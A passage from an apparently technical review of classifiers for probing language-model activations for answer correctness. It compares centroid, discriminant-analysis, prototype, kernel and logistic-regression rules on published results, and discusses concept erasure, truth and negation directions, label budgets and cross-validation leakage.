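The argument applies to any set of examples, including the training set. Once the two training means are equal, logistic regression fits the training data best by ignoring the activations, so its AUC will be near 0.5 whatever else the activations contain. The classes with standard deviations of 1 and 2 had equal means before any deletion, so a linear probe would already be at chance, while a quadratic rule would still have an AUC of 0.70.

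*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative by AUC, which measures ranking and is not a convex loss, when the class means are equal. Suppose three correct answers score 1, a fourth scores −3, and all incorrect answers score 0. Both classes have a mean of 0, yet the AUC is 0.75. This can happen with skewed classes but not with Gaussian ones, whose scores are symmetric around the shared mean. Even with skewed classes, fitting a logistic regression after the deletion doesn't favor such a score.

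Iterative nullspace projection doesn't equalise the means, so the same five models still had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 deletions.

Testing for covariance differences would require running a quadratic classifier after the deletion, which neither main study reports. Researchers who work on removing concepts from activations treat these differences as a separate problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* evaluates its erased data with nonlinear classifiers because they may recover what a linear one can't. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, remove the signal in stages. LEACE first equalises the class means, and CovMatch then deletes the leading directions along which the class covariances differ. Finally, an iterative procedure targets what a small neural network can still detect. They report better results with the two preliminary steps in experiments on 13 language models and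 on image data. This supports treating covariance as a possible second source of signal, but it doesn't establish that covariance carries a signal for correctness.

A researcher could test this in the reduced subspace by deleting δ from the eight PLS coordinates using only the training folds, fitting QDA in the remaining seven dimensions, and scoring the held-out answers. An AUC near 0.5 would be good evidence against a useful covariance difference in those directions. An AUC of 0.6 or more would mean that the mean shift is not the only signal.

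The same deletion should apply to every answer regardless of its label. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) explains that a quadratic version of LEACE can add information about the label while removing the covariance difference. The paper's alternative applies one transformation to all the data, which avoids this problem but removes only part of the quadratic signal.

### Kernel SVMs, density estimates and neural networks

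Other experiments compare linear probes with classifiers whose boundaries can take almost any shape. A kernel support vector machine (SVM) scores a new activation by its similarity to selected training examples, and its boundary can curve freely if the similarity function is suitable. Cho and colleagues tested a kernel SVM in the same 8 PLS dimensions as their linear probe.

| Model | Linear probe | Kernel SVM | Difference |
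|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.757 | 0.743 | −0.014 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.787 | 0.779 | −0.008 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.777 | 0.773 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.881 | 0.857 | −0.024 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.859 | 0.842 | −0.017 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.846 | 0.822 | −0.024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.922 | 0.906 | −0.016 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.885 | 0.878 | −0.007 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.890 | 0.880 | −0.010 |

The kernel SVM is worse on every model, by 0.014 on average, and on two of them the gap exceeds the 0.02 that the main text gives as the maximum. The extra flexibility clearly hurts here, but the best possible boundary could still be curved, because a flexible classifier does worse whenever fitting noise adds more error than the curvature removes. The paper also doesn't specify which kernel the SVM used or how it was tuned. On Qwen2-7B, QDA scored 0.011 higher than logistic regression in one run, and the SVM scored 0.007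 lower in another. These results would make sense if the boundary were slightly curved, since QDA adds only one specific kind of curvature.

The paper's density estimate has a similar problem. Cho and colleagues used a smoothing method to estimate each class's density around a point, and scored answers by the ratio of the two densities. The AUC was 0.701, against 0.773 for the linear probe. This result doesn't show whether the classes differ in shape, though Cho and colleagues take it as a sign that they differ only in location. The ratio of the true densities would give the best possible ranking whether the classes differ in location, shape or both. The lower AUC must therefore come from errors in the estimated densities, which are hard to avoid in eight dimensions with so few examples.

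Lee and colleagues tested a neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), on full activations. It had one layer of 256 units and used dropout, which randomly switches units off during training to limit overfitting. Its AUC was within 0.002 of L2 logistic regression's in all nine conditions, and both averaged 0.952. The MLP was ahead by 0.001 on TruthfulQA for all three models, and tied or slightly behind on the other two datasets.

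This is the best evidence in either paper that curved boundaries help little in practice in the paired-answer setting. Unlike the SVM, the MLP didn't lose accuracy, so overfitting is a less convincing explanation for why it did no better. But it was trained on only about 3,300 to 16,000 examples with roughly 4,000 coordinates each, so it could easily have missed a covariance difference that QDA would detect in eight dimensions.

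Regularisation can also determine whether a linear or a nonlinear classifier scores higher. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.935 with a weak penalty and 0.957 with a strong one, while an MLP had an AUC of 0.950. Someone who tried only the weak penalty would have concluded that the signal was nonlinear.

### Between LDA and QDA

There is also a middle way between one shared matrix and two separate ones. In 1989, Jerome Friedman proposed regularised discriminant analysis, which blends them in two steps. Let S_c be the covariance of the correct answers and S the covariance pooled over both classes. For classes of equal size, the matrix for the correct answers is

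Σ_c(λ) = (1 − λ)S_c + λS

Σ_c(λ, γ) = (1 − γ)Σ_c(λ) + γv_c I

where v_c is the average variance on the diagonal of Σ_c(λ). The incorrect answers get a matrix of the same form. The first step pulls the two classes towards a common shape, and the second is shrinkage towards a round one. In the one-dimensional example, the variances are 1 and 4 and the pooled variance is 2.5, so λ = 0.5 gives 1.75 and 3.25.

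The extreme settings of λ and γ include all the Gaussian rules so far:

| λ | γ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | QDA |
| 1 | 0 | LDA |
| 1 | 1 | Squared distance to the class means |
| 0 | 1 | A round cloud for each class, with its own size |

The last of these needs only 18 numbers in eight dimensions, two more than the centroid rule, and can account for one class being more spread out overall. It would be a natural first test of the covariance question, but neither main study includes it or any of the intermediate settings.

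Researchers normally choose λ and γ by cross-validation within the training data. On TruthfulQA, AUC varies by only 0.008 across the classifiers from centroid distance to QDA, so the selected values would probably change a lot from fold to fold.

The best setting can also change with the dataset. Gao (2026), in *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?*, classified enzymes from the activations of five protein models, reduced to 256 dimensions with PCA. On a dataset with 348 classes, one shared covariance matrix was the most accurate for all five models, beating separate matrices by 6 to 22 percentage points. On a dataset with 4,788 classes, separate matrices were better for four of the five, by 3 to 7 points. The exception, GearNet-Edge, did much better with a shared matrix on both datasets.

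These accuracies come from problems with hundreds or thousands of classes, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to classifying answers as correct or incorrect. Gao recommends adapting the amount of sharing to the data, as λ does. But a version that divided the classes into eight groups, each with its own matrix, was less accurate than both full sharing and no sharing in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset.

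## Several prototypes per class

QDA gives each class its own shape but only one centre. If the correct answers form two separate groups, their average can fall between the groups, where there are no correct answers. A multi-prototype rule has several centres per class, so it can give each group its own centre.

### K-means inside each class

Cho and colleagues place the prototypes with k-means clustering. With k prototypes per class, the procedure is:

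1. Take the PLS scores of the correct training answers and choose k starting centres.
2. Assign each correct answer to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no answer changes centre.
5. Do the same for the incorrect answers.
6. Give a new activation the class of the nearest of the 2k centres.

Steps 2 and 3 can only lower the sum of squared distances between answers and their centres, but they may not reach the lowest possible sum. Software therefore usually runs k-means from several starting positions and keeps the result with the lowest sum. K-means clusters each class without using the other, so it does not favour centres that separate the classes.

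Computing an AUC also requires a score. The paper doesn't specify the one it uses, but a natural choice is the distance to the nearest incorrect prototype minus the distance to the nearest correct one. With k = 1, this is the centroid rule with unsquared distances. With more prototypes, the boundary consists of straight pieces, each on the perpendicular bisector between a correct and an incorrect prototype.

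### Two and three prototypes on Qwen2-7B

In the six-way comparison, extra prototypes lowered the AUC:

| Prototypes per class | AUC | Standard deviation between folds | Difference from one prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.043 | |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.044 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 0.897 | 0.045 | −0.016 |

The main text of *The Confidence Manifold* reports a 1.3 to 2.4 percentage point drop in performance from using several prototypes per class. That is the drop relative to logistic regression, and it is 1.6 to 2.7 points relative to a single centroid.

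The number of parameters doesn't explain the loss. In eight dimensions, two prototypes per class take 32 numbers and three take 48, while QDA takes 88 and had the highest AUC of the six methods. If adding prototypes caused the loss by itself, three per class should also have done worse than two. The gap between two and three is small enough to be chance, but the prototypes' positions could also explain it.

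### How extra prototypes can hurt

K-means tends to split a cloud of points along the direction in which they spread most, because that reduces the squared distances to the centres most. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best two centres are 0.80s on either side of the mean. The best three are the mean and the points 1.22s on either side of it.

If both classes split in the same way at right angles to the mean difference, using several prototypes per class gives the same boundary as using the class means. For example, with correct prototypes at (1, 2.4) and (1, −2.4) and incorrect ones at (−1, 2.4) and (−1, −2.4), the boundary is the line x = 0, as it is for the class means (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

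But suppose the second coordinate has nothing to do with correctness, which makes x = 0 the right boundary, and the training sample of incorrect answers is lopsided. K-means puts one prototype at (−1, 3.6) with a quarter of the class and the other at (−1, −1.2) with the rest. The incorrect mean is still (−1, 0), because 0.25 × 3.6 − 0.75 × 1.2 = 0, so the centroid rule keeps the boundary x = 0.

A new answer at (0.2, 3.8) is 3.88 from the correct mean and 3.98 from the incorrect mean, so the centroid rule classifies it as correct. But it is 1.61 from the nearest correct prototype and 1.22 from the nearest incorrect one, so the prototype rule classifies it as incorrect. The prototype rule's boundary zigzags between x = −1.08 and x = 1.08 in the middle of the data. Even the correct class mean, (1, 0), falls on the incorrect side, because it is 2.40 from the nearest correct prototype and 2.33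 from the nearest incorrect one.

A split along the mean difference can hurt even without sampling error. The first PLS score of Qwen2-7B has an AUC of 0.842 by itself. For two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to means 1.42 standard deviations apart, say at 0.71 and −0.71. Placing the ideal k-means centres in each class gives:

| Prototypes per class | Correct centres | Incorrect centres | AUC |
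|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2 | −0.09, 1.51 | −1.51, 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 3 | −0.51, 0.71, 1.93 | −1.93, −0.71, 0.51 | 0.77 |

With two prototypes per class, the lower correct centre falls below the upper incorrect centre whenever the class means are less than 1.6 standard deviations apart along the direction of the split. The rule then classifies answers between 0 and 0.80 as incorrect and answers between −0.80 and 0 as correct, which is backwards.

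The calculation puts the three rules in the same order as the real results, with one prototype per class best and two per class worst. It overstates the losses, partly because it ignores the other seven PLS scores, which also help separate the classes. It also assumes that k-means splits along the first score, which is likely only if that score has the largest spread.

Some evidence from other tasks suggests that activations within a class vary in directions that cause errors. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, classified photographs into 1,000 categories from a vision model's activations, with one centroid per category. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100% when they randomly rotated each category's activations around its centroid, which changed the directions of the spread but not its size. The same operation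 removed all the errors in a word-prediction task with Qwen3-32B. So in these models the errors came from spread along the directions of the centroids, including those of other classes.

Adding prototypes also leaves fewer examples for each one, but this probably matters less here. If each question supplies one correct and one incorrect answer, a training set has about 654 correct answers. A single mean then has a standard error of 0.039 in a coordinate with standard deviation 1. With three equal clusters, each centre averages 218 answers, and its standard error is at most about 0.07 if the clustering is stable. These errors are small compared with the distance between the classes.

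### When several prototypes help

Suppose the correct answers cluster around (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the incorrect ones around (2, −2) and (−2, 2), with all four clusters the same size. Both class means are then (0, 0), so neither the centroid rule nor LDA does better than guessing.

With two prototypes per class, k-means finds the four clusters. An answer at (1.5, 2.3) is 0.58 from the nearest correct prototype and 3.51 from the nearest incorrect one, so the rule classifies it as correct.

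QDA works here too, although it still has only one centre per class. If each cluster has variance 1 in both coordinates, the two covariance matrices are

Σ_c = (5, 4; 4, 5) and Σ_i = (5, −4; −4, 5)

where the semicolon separates the rows. With equally common classes, the QDA score comes out at 8xy/9. It is positive when the two coordinates have the same sign, which is true of both correct clusters. Several clusters can therefore show up as a covariance difference, and QDA may detect them without being told how many there are.

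### Does a worse score prove that each class is one cluster?

Cho and colleagues take the lower scores of the k-means rules as direct evidence that each class is a single, roughly Gaussian cluster. The bell-curve calculation shows that such classes could produce these results. But classes with several clusters could produce the same results if k-means splits the classes in the wrong place.

For example, k-means fails on the four-cluster data if we add a third coordinate with a standard deviation of 5 and no relation to correctness. Splitting a class into its true clusters lowers the average squared distance to the nearest centre by 8, but splitting it along the third coordinate lowers it by about 16, so k-means produces the second split. Both classes then get prototypes near (0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, −4), and the AUC falls to about 0.5, even though each class has two well-separated clusters.

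PLS can also discard the directions that separate some clusters before k-means runs. It builds its directions from the difference between the class means, which is zero in the four-cluster example. In real data, sampling noise would make the difference slightly nonzero, but PLS would still keep the directions that separate the clusters only by chance. The k-means result therefore applies to the eight PLS scores and gives little evidence about clusters elsewhere in the activation.

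Lee and colleagues reject normality in all nine conditions and report excess kurtosis from −1.1 to +0.2. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and negative for flatter distributions. A uniform distribution has −1.2, and two equal bell curves 3.4 standard deviations apart would give −1.1. At least one of their conditions therefore looks quite unlike a single Gaussian, but this doesn't establish that there are clusters, and the results come from other models and partly from other datasets.

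The single-cluster reading is plausible for TruthfulQA on Qwen2-7B. Still, it rests on one model, one dataset and one clustering method.

### Affirmative and negated statements

The best-documented case of several clusters involves negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, collected true and false statements on six topics and added a negated version of each. Their main model was the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, and they read the last token at layer 12. They approximate an activation as

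a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements on the same topic with the same polarity (affirmative or negated). The label τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction that reverses under negation.

| Statement | Truth and polarity | Offset from μ |
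|---|---|---|
| The city of Bhopal is in India. | true, affirmative | t_G + t_P |
| The giant anteater is a fish. | false, affirmative | −t_G − t_P |
| The Spanish word "dos" does not mean "enemy". | true, negated | t_G − t_P |
| The moon does not orbit around the Earth. | false, negated | −t_G + t_P |

If we plot polarity on the horizontal axis and position along t_P on the vertical axis, the true affirmative statements are at the top right, the true negated ones at the bottom left, and the false statements in the other two corners, as in the four-cluster example. In the real data, the class means differ only because of t_G, which separates true from false statements of both polarities with an AUC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUC is close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

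With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels and the difference between the class means is 2t_G. With only affirmative statements, the difference is 2(t_G + t_P). Along t_G + t_P, the scores of true and false negated statements differ by an amount proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is near zero when t_G and t_P are about equally long. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can therefore fail on negated ones.

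Bürger and colleagues trained probes on both polarities and tested them on a held-out topic. A mean-difference probe with a fitted threshold reached 92.2% accuracy, and logistic regression reached 94.6%. Their own method reached 93.9%. It projects activations onto t_G and a polarity direction, then fits a logistic regression to the two scores. One mean per class therefore came close to the best linear method despite the two clusters. On 104 unambiguous lies and truthful replies that the model wrote in role-play scenarios, the mean-difference probe reached 90.5%, logistic regression 79%, and their own method 93.8%. They suggest that a nonlinear rule using both t_G and t_P might be more accurate, but they did not test one.

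Later work supports the basic picture and adds detail:

- *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds three orthogonal directions in Llama-2 that together encode truth and polarity. One tracks whether the statement would be true without its negation. This is also what t_P tracks, since τp is +1 exactly when the unnegated claim is true.
- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G only about 10%.
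- *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same four types of statement on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a set of curated pairs, one truth axis had an AUC of 0.938 and a full linear probe 0.989, so one axis missed some of the available information there too.
- *Social Priors* (2026) refits t_G on Qwen3-32B and reports an AUC of 1.0 within each polarity.

The layer result suggests that extra prototypes are most likely to help in early layers, where t_P dominates and the class means are close together relative to the clusters. In later layers, t_G is strong enough for a single mean per class to work well.

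*The Confidence Manifold* lists negation among its limitations. Many true TruthfulQA answers deny a misconception, so its data probably include both affirmative and negated answers. Labelling the answers by polarity and using one prototype for each combination of class and polarity would be a better test than finding the groups with k-means.

### Mixed datasets and different answers

Combining datasets can also create clusters. Suppose that in each of two datasets the correct and incorrect means are 2 standard deviations apart, but the two mean differences are at right angles. Combining the datasets averages the two differences. The resulting direction separates the classes in each dataset by only 2/√2 = 1.41 standard deviations, which lowers the AUC within a dataset from 0.92 to 0.84. Using one prototype per class and dataset would restore the AUC to 0.92 if the datasets are far enough apart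 that each answer's nearest prototypes come from its own dataset.

Lee and colleagues found that the mean differences of their three datasets are nearly at right angles, and they suggest that each dataset contains different kinds of hallucination. If so, the incorrect class in pooled data would have a cluster for each kind of error. They also found similar mean differences in two halves of TruthfulQA, divided by question category, which supports using one mean per class within that dataset. Neither main study tested several prototypes per class on pooled data.

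There can be many more clusters in the own-answer setting. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, such as countries and sports. He read the activation at the end of the prompt and computed one centroid for each answer the model gave, right or wrong. In the best layer of each model, the activations for 86% to 94% of new questions were closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give. Distances were Euclidean and computed on 128 whitened principal components.

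The activation for a question that the model wrongly answers with "Chile" therefore lies near the activations for questions that it correctly answers with "Chile". If we divide these activations into a correct and an incorrect class, both classes contain a Chile cluster in almost the same place. K-means would tend to find these clusters, and we could then use the nearest prototype to tell which answer the model gave, but it would help very little in telling whether that answer is right. Extra prototypes could make the classifier worse even though each class would have dozens of real clusters.

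### Mixture models and learned prototypes

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed a more careful version of the prototype rule in 1996, called mixture discriminant analysis. It models each class as a weighted sum of Gaussians that all share one covariance matrix:

density of class c at h = Σ_r π_cr N(h; μ_cr, Σ)

The weights π_cr are the shares of the class in each cluster and add up to 1. The fitting procedure alternates between two steps, like k-means:

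1. Compute the probability that each training answer belongs to each Gaussian in its class.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to update the means, the cluster shares and the common covariance matrix.

K-means assigns each answer entirely to one cluster, which forces the centres apart even when the answers form a single bell curve. In a mixture model, an answer can belong partly to several clusters, and two Gaussians can end up in nearly the same place if the data don't support a split. With one Gaussian per class, the method is LDA. With two per class in eight dimensions, it has fewer parameters than QDA, at 70 including two free weights.

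The weights can also change the classification. In the lopsided example, the incorrect prototype at (−1, 3.6) holds only a quarter of its class, while the nearest correct prototype holds half of its class. If the common covariance is the identity matrix, the densities at (0.2, 3.8) are in the ratio 0.136 to 0.119 in favour of correct, so the mixture model classifies that point as correct, as the class means do. It also puts the correct class mean, (1, 0), back on the correct side.

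Mixtures would also allow a more direct test of the single-cluster claim, one that doesn't depend on how well the rule separates the classes. A researcher could fit one, two and three Gaussians to each class on the training folds and compare the probabilities they assign to held-out answers of the same class. If one Gaussian did as well as two or three, that would be good evidence that the class forms a single cluster in the PLS subspace.

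*Anatomy of a Lie* (2026) looks for hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. It fits a Gaussian mixture to internal states from correctly answered questions, after filtering out apparent lucky guesses, and scores a new state v by its surprisal, −log p(v). The paper's reason for using a mixture is the hypothesis that different valid processes, such as recognising an object and reasoning about how objects relate, form separate clusters. Unlike the rules above, this detector has no model of the incorrect class, so it flags unusual states whether or not they resemble known errors.

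*MD-ProTector* (2026) learns several prototypes per class to distinguish human-written text from text written by a language model. It trains the prototypes together with the network that represents the text. One part of the training objective keeps each class's prototypes aligned with a central point, and another spreads them according to the variation that remains around that point. This avoids a weakness of k-means, which places its centres without regard to the classification task. But training can also change the representation to suit the prototypes, so good results wouldn't show that fixed activations already contain several clusters.

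### Every training example as a prototype

If every training example is a prototype, the rule is nearest-neighbour classification. The version in *The Confidence Manifold* takes a vote among the 10 nearest training answers. The nearest-convex-hull rule uses every point inside a class's hull as a prototype, not just the training examples.

The table gives both AUCs in 8 PLS dimensions, with the difference from the linear probe in brackets.

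| Model | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours | Nearest convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.757 | 0.752 (−0.005) | 0.714 (−0.043) |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.787 | 0.787 (0.000) | 0.746 (−0.041) |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.777 | 0.779 (+0.002) | 0.754 (−0.023) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.881 | 0.864 (−0.017) | 0.849 (−0.032) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.859 | 0.847 (−0.012) | 0.808 (−0.051) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.846 | 0.817 (−0.029) | 0.818 (−0.028) |
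| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.922 | 0.903 (−0.019) | 0.900 (−0.022) |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.885 | 0.875 (−0.010) | 0.849 (−0.036) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.890 | 0.883 (−0.007) | 0.851 (−0.039) |

Like the convex-hull scores, the nearest-neighbour score on Gemma-2-2B falls outside the 0.02 margin that Cho and colleagues claim for all their geometric classifiers.

Nearest neighbours do worse than the linear probe by 0.011 on average, and worse than the centroid rule by 0.017. On Qwen2-7B, the gap to the linear probe is 0.010, compared with 0.024 for two k-means prototypes and 0.013 for three, though the k-means figures come from a different run. The gap therefore doesn't simply grow with the number of prototypes, which again suggests that the problem is where k-means places them. Part of the nearest-neighbour gap may arise because a simple vote among 10 neighbours has only 11 possible results, so many pairs of answers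 tie.

Kernel density estimation also uses every training answer. It centres a small bell curve on each one and adds the curves up. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, on an unnamed model, it scored 0.701, against 0.748 for nearest neighbours, 0.771 for centroid distance and 0.773 for the linear probe. They set the width of the curves by Scott's rule, which multiplies the data's standard deviation by n^(−1/(d + 4)). For 650 answers in 8 dimensions, the factor is 0.58. Two random answers from a round Gaussian cloud in 8 dimensions are typically about 4 standard deviations apart, or nearly 7 of these widths, and at that distance a bell curve is practically zero. The estimated density at a new answer therefore depends on a handful of training answers, which makes it very noisy.

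The convex-hull rule has a different weakness, because it depends on the most extreme training points. Suppose the answers labelled correct score between −1 and 4 on a single axis, except for one unusual or mislabelled answer at −3. The correct hull then extends down to −3, so every incorrect answer between −3 and −1 has distance 0 to the correct class. A hull also includes the space between clusters. In the four-cluster example, the hulls of the two classes cross at the origin, where neither class has many answers. The rule's low AUCs are therefore no evidence about how many clusters each class has.

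## Comparison with logistic regression: labels, data splits and error bars

Logistic regression fits the boundary between correct and incorrect answers directly, whereas the earlier rules derive it from a description of each class. It assigns each answer the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) of being correct and fits w and b to make the training labels as likely as possible. In the PLS subspace, its AUC is usually within about 0.01 of the centroid rule's, so the number of labels, the data split and chance can all change which method has the higher AUC.

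### Why two means take fewer labels to learn

Every training answer counts equally towards a class mean. In logistic regression, an answer's influence on the fit is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 on the decision boundary and about 0.01 for an answer that the probe classifies with 99% confidence. The fit depends mainly on the ambiguous answers, so the effective sample size with 100 labels is less than 100.

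Take two round Gaussian classes of equal size, with variance 1 in every coordinate and means 1.9 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.91. With n labels in total, each weight at right angles to the true mean difference has roughly this sampling variance:

| Rule | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|
| Distance to class means | 4/n |
| LDA | 7.6/n |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 8.3/n |

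At an AUC of 0.91, logistic regression needs about twice as many labels as the centroid rule to get equally accurate weights, but only 9% more than LDA. Most of the centroid rule's advantage over logistic regression therefore comes from not estimating a covariance matrix. Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with LDA in 1975 and found it typically between half and two-thirds as efficient, but that range applies to classes about 3 to 3.5 standard deviations apart, where the AUC is above 0.98.

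In 2001, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, which ignores correlations between coordinates within each class. They showed that naive Bayes can approach its best accuracy with a number of labels that grows only with the logarithm of the number of coordinates, while for logistic regression the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. But the best accuracy of naive Bayes may be lower, so logistic regression often overtakes it once there are enough labels.

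The centroid rule can also stop improving as labels are added. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 9, more labels would never raise its AUC above 0.81, while logistic regression would approach 0.93. Unusual answers also affect the centroid rule more than they affect logistic regression. Suppose the incorrect answers centre on (−1, 0) and the correct ones on (1, 0), except for a tenth of the correct answers at (1, 20). These move the correct mean to (1, 2), which turns the centroid rule's weights by 45 degrees. Logistic regression's weights would turn much less, because answers that it already classifies correctly and confidently have almost no influence on them.

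### The measured label budgets

Cho and colleagues varied the number of labels on Qwen2-7B. For each number, they fitted both the 8 PLS dimensions and the classifier on that many labels, half of them for correct answers, and scored the held-out fold. They repeated this with five random seeds and five folds. The last column below gives the lead that the round-Gaussian calculation predicts for fixed coordinates. This prediction is rough at 25 labels and meaningless at 10.

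| Labels | Centroid distance | Logistic regression | Measured lead | Predicted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.636 | +0.001 | |
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.785 | −0.005 | +0.027 |
| 50 | 0.827 | 0.825 | +0.002 | +0.016 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.865 | +0.005 | +0.008 |
| 200 | 0.893 | 0.878 | +0.015 | +0.004 |
| 400 | 0.907 | 0.894 | +0.012 | +0.002 |

(The paper computed the measured leads before rounding.)

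The centroid rule and logistic regression perform equally well with up to 100 labels, and the centroid rule does better with 200 and 400. This is nearly the reverse of the prediction. The centroid rule's AUC with 200 labels is about the same as logistic regression's with 400.

The main text of *The Confidence Manifold* gives the usual explanation, that estimating a mean takes fewer labels than estimating a separating hyperplane. This would make the lead over logistic regression largest when labels are fewest. An appendix argues instead that PLS has already captured the useful structure, so the best boundary is the perpendicular bisector between the means and logistic regression can't improve on it. That could explain why logistic regression does no better, but not why it does worse, since it can also represent the perpendicular bisector and should get closer to it with more labels.

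The projection is a more likely explanation. PLS is fitted to the same few labels, so both rules use badly estimated coordinates, which would explain why both do poorly with 10 labels. PLS also separates its own training answers better than new ones. With very few labels, the first component may separate the training answers almost completely, so both rules rely on it and score about the same. With a few hundred, logistic regression may also use the later components, which look more informative on the training answers than they are. The centroid rule gives these components less weight if their variances are small.

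With more labels, the later components should become reliable and the gap should close. It does seem to close with the whole training set, where centroid distance reaches 0.913 and logistic regression 0.910 in the six-way comparison. To test this explanation, a researcher could fit PLS on half of the labels and the classifier on the other half, so that the classifier is trained on scores for examples that weren't used to fit PLS. A stronger penalty on the weights might also close the gap.

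On GPT-2, with 5 PLS dimensions, the two rules stay within 0.01 of each other at every budget:

| Labels | Centroid distance | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The main text describes these budgets as per class. If they are, the totals are twice as large. The paper also says that 25 labels give 89% of full-data performance, but this percentage includes the 0.5 that random scores would get. If the percentage is right, full-data performance must be about 0.775, so 25 labels give 69% of the improvement over chance.

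### Logistic regression on the full activation

Logistic regression doesn't need PLS if a penalty keeps its weights small. The usual L2 version minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the log losses on the training answers)

so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Lee and colleagues tried several values on Qwen2.5-7B and found C = 0.001 best on all three datasets. Cho and colleagues use C = 0.1, a penalty a hundred times weaker.

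On every dataset that Lee and colleagues tested, the full-width probe with the strong penalty has a higher AUC than logistic regression on five PLS dimensions. The AUCs are averages over their three models.

| Dataset | 5 PLS dimensions | Full activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.926 | 0.940 | +0.014 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | 0.948 | 0.961 | +0.013 |
| FaithDial | 0.948 | 0.954 | +0.006 |

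As mentioned earlier, PLS is ahead with up to 200 labels and full width is ahead from 500, on average across six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. This crossover is what one would expect if discarding directions acts as crude regularisation.

Useful information is also spread across many coordinates. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues selected 200 coordinates with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and a probe on these reached 0.933. A probe on 100 randomly chosen coordinates still reached 0.840. Five PLS dimensions do better than the 200 selected coordinates, probably because each PLS dimension combines all the coordinates.

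The headline probe scores in *The Confidence Manifold* seem to support full width as well. They are higher than the best subspace scores in its dimension sweep:

| Model | Headline probe | Best PLS subspace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.758 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.84 | 0.790 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.94 | 0.896 |

The 0.044 gap on Qwen2-7B may not come from using the full activation, because the two columns come from separate experiments. The paper labels both as grouped cross-validation but doesn't give the headline probe's width beside its score. Its scores for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA with 8 PLS dimensions range from 0.885 to 0.924 across five tables, so differences between experiments can account for almost the whole gap. Another table, which also omits the probe's width, lists a "linear probe" at 0.916 for this model, close to the centroid rule's 0.913 in 8 dimensions.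 Across nine models, this probe averages 0.015 below the centroid rule.

Comparing the centroid rule in a PLS subspace with a strongly penalised full-width probe on the same grouped folds would answer the question directly, but neither paper does this.

### Answers to one question on both sides of a split

The full-width probe's advantage in Lee and colleagues' results could partly come from leakage, since they don't mention grouping answers by question. If a typical TruthfulQA question contributes five answers, then for each answer in the test set, each of the other four has an 80% chance of being in the training set, and the chance that none of them is there is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

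Siblings can help a probe in two ways. Some correct answers to a question may be rewordings of one another, such as "no" and "no, it doesn't", so a probe that has learned one will recognise the other. And if most of a question's answers are incorrect, learning to recognise the question helps predict the label. A probe with about 4,000 weights can learn such details more easily than one that uses only two or five PLS scores, although PLS can also pick up some of them.

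Leakage could produce the crossover between 200 and 500 labels. If a researcher draws 200 training labels at random from the 4,135 TruthfulQA examples, a test answer shares its question with an average of 0.2 training answers. The average rises to 0.5 with 500 labels and to 3.2 with a full training set. The advantage from recognising answers to the same question would therefore grow with the number of labels, just as the advantage from better estimates does.

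HaluEval-Dialogue provides some evidence against leakage as the main cause. Its 20,000 examples probably consist of one factual and one hallucinated reply to each of 10,000 conversations. Recognising a conversation from training would then lead a probe to predict the wrong label, yet the full-width probe leads by 0.013 on this dataset, almost as much as on TruthfulQA.

The random-label test can't detect this kind of leakage because it gives answers to the same question unrelated labels. Recognising the question then no longer helps, so the AUC of 0.500 would be the same with or without grouping. Both papers link to public code, and the line that creates the folds would show whether Lee and colleagues grouped the answers. If they did not, leakage is only a possibility until someone repeats the comparison with grouped folds. A larger drop for the full-width probe than for the PLS probes would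 be good evidence of leakage.

### Reading the error bars

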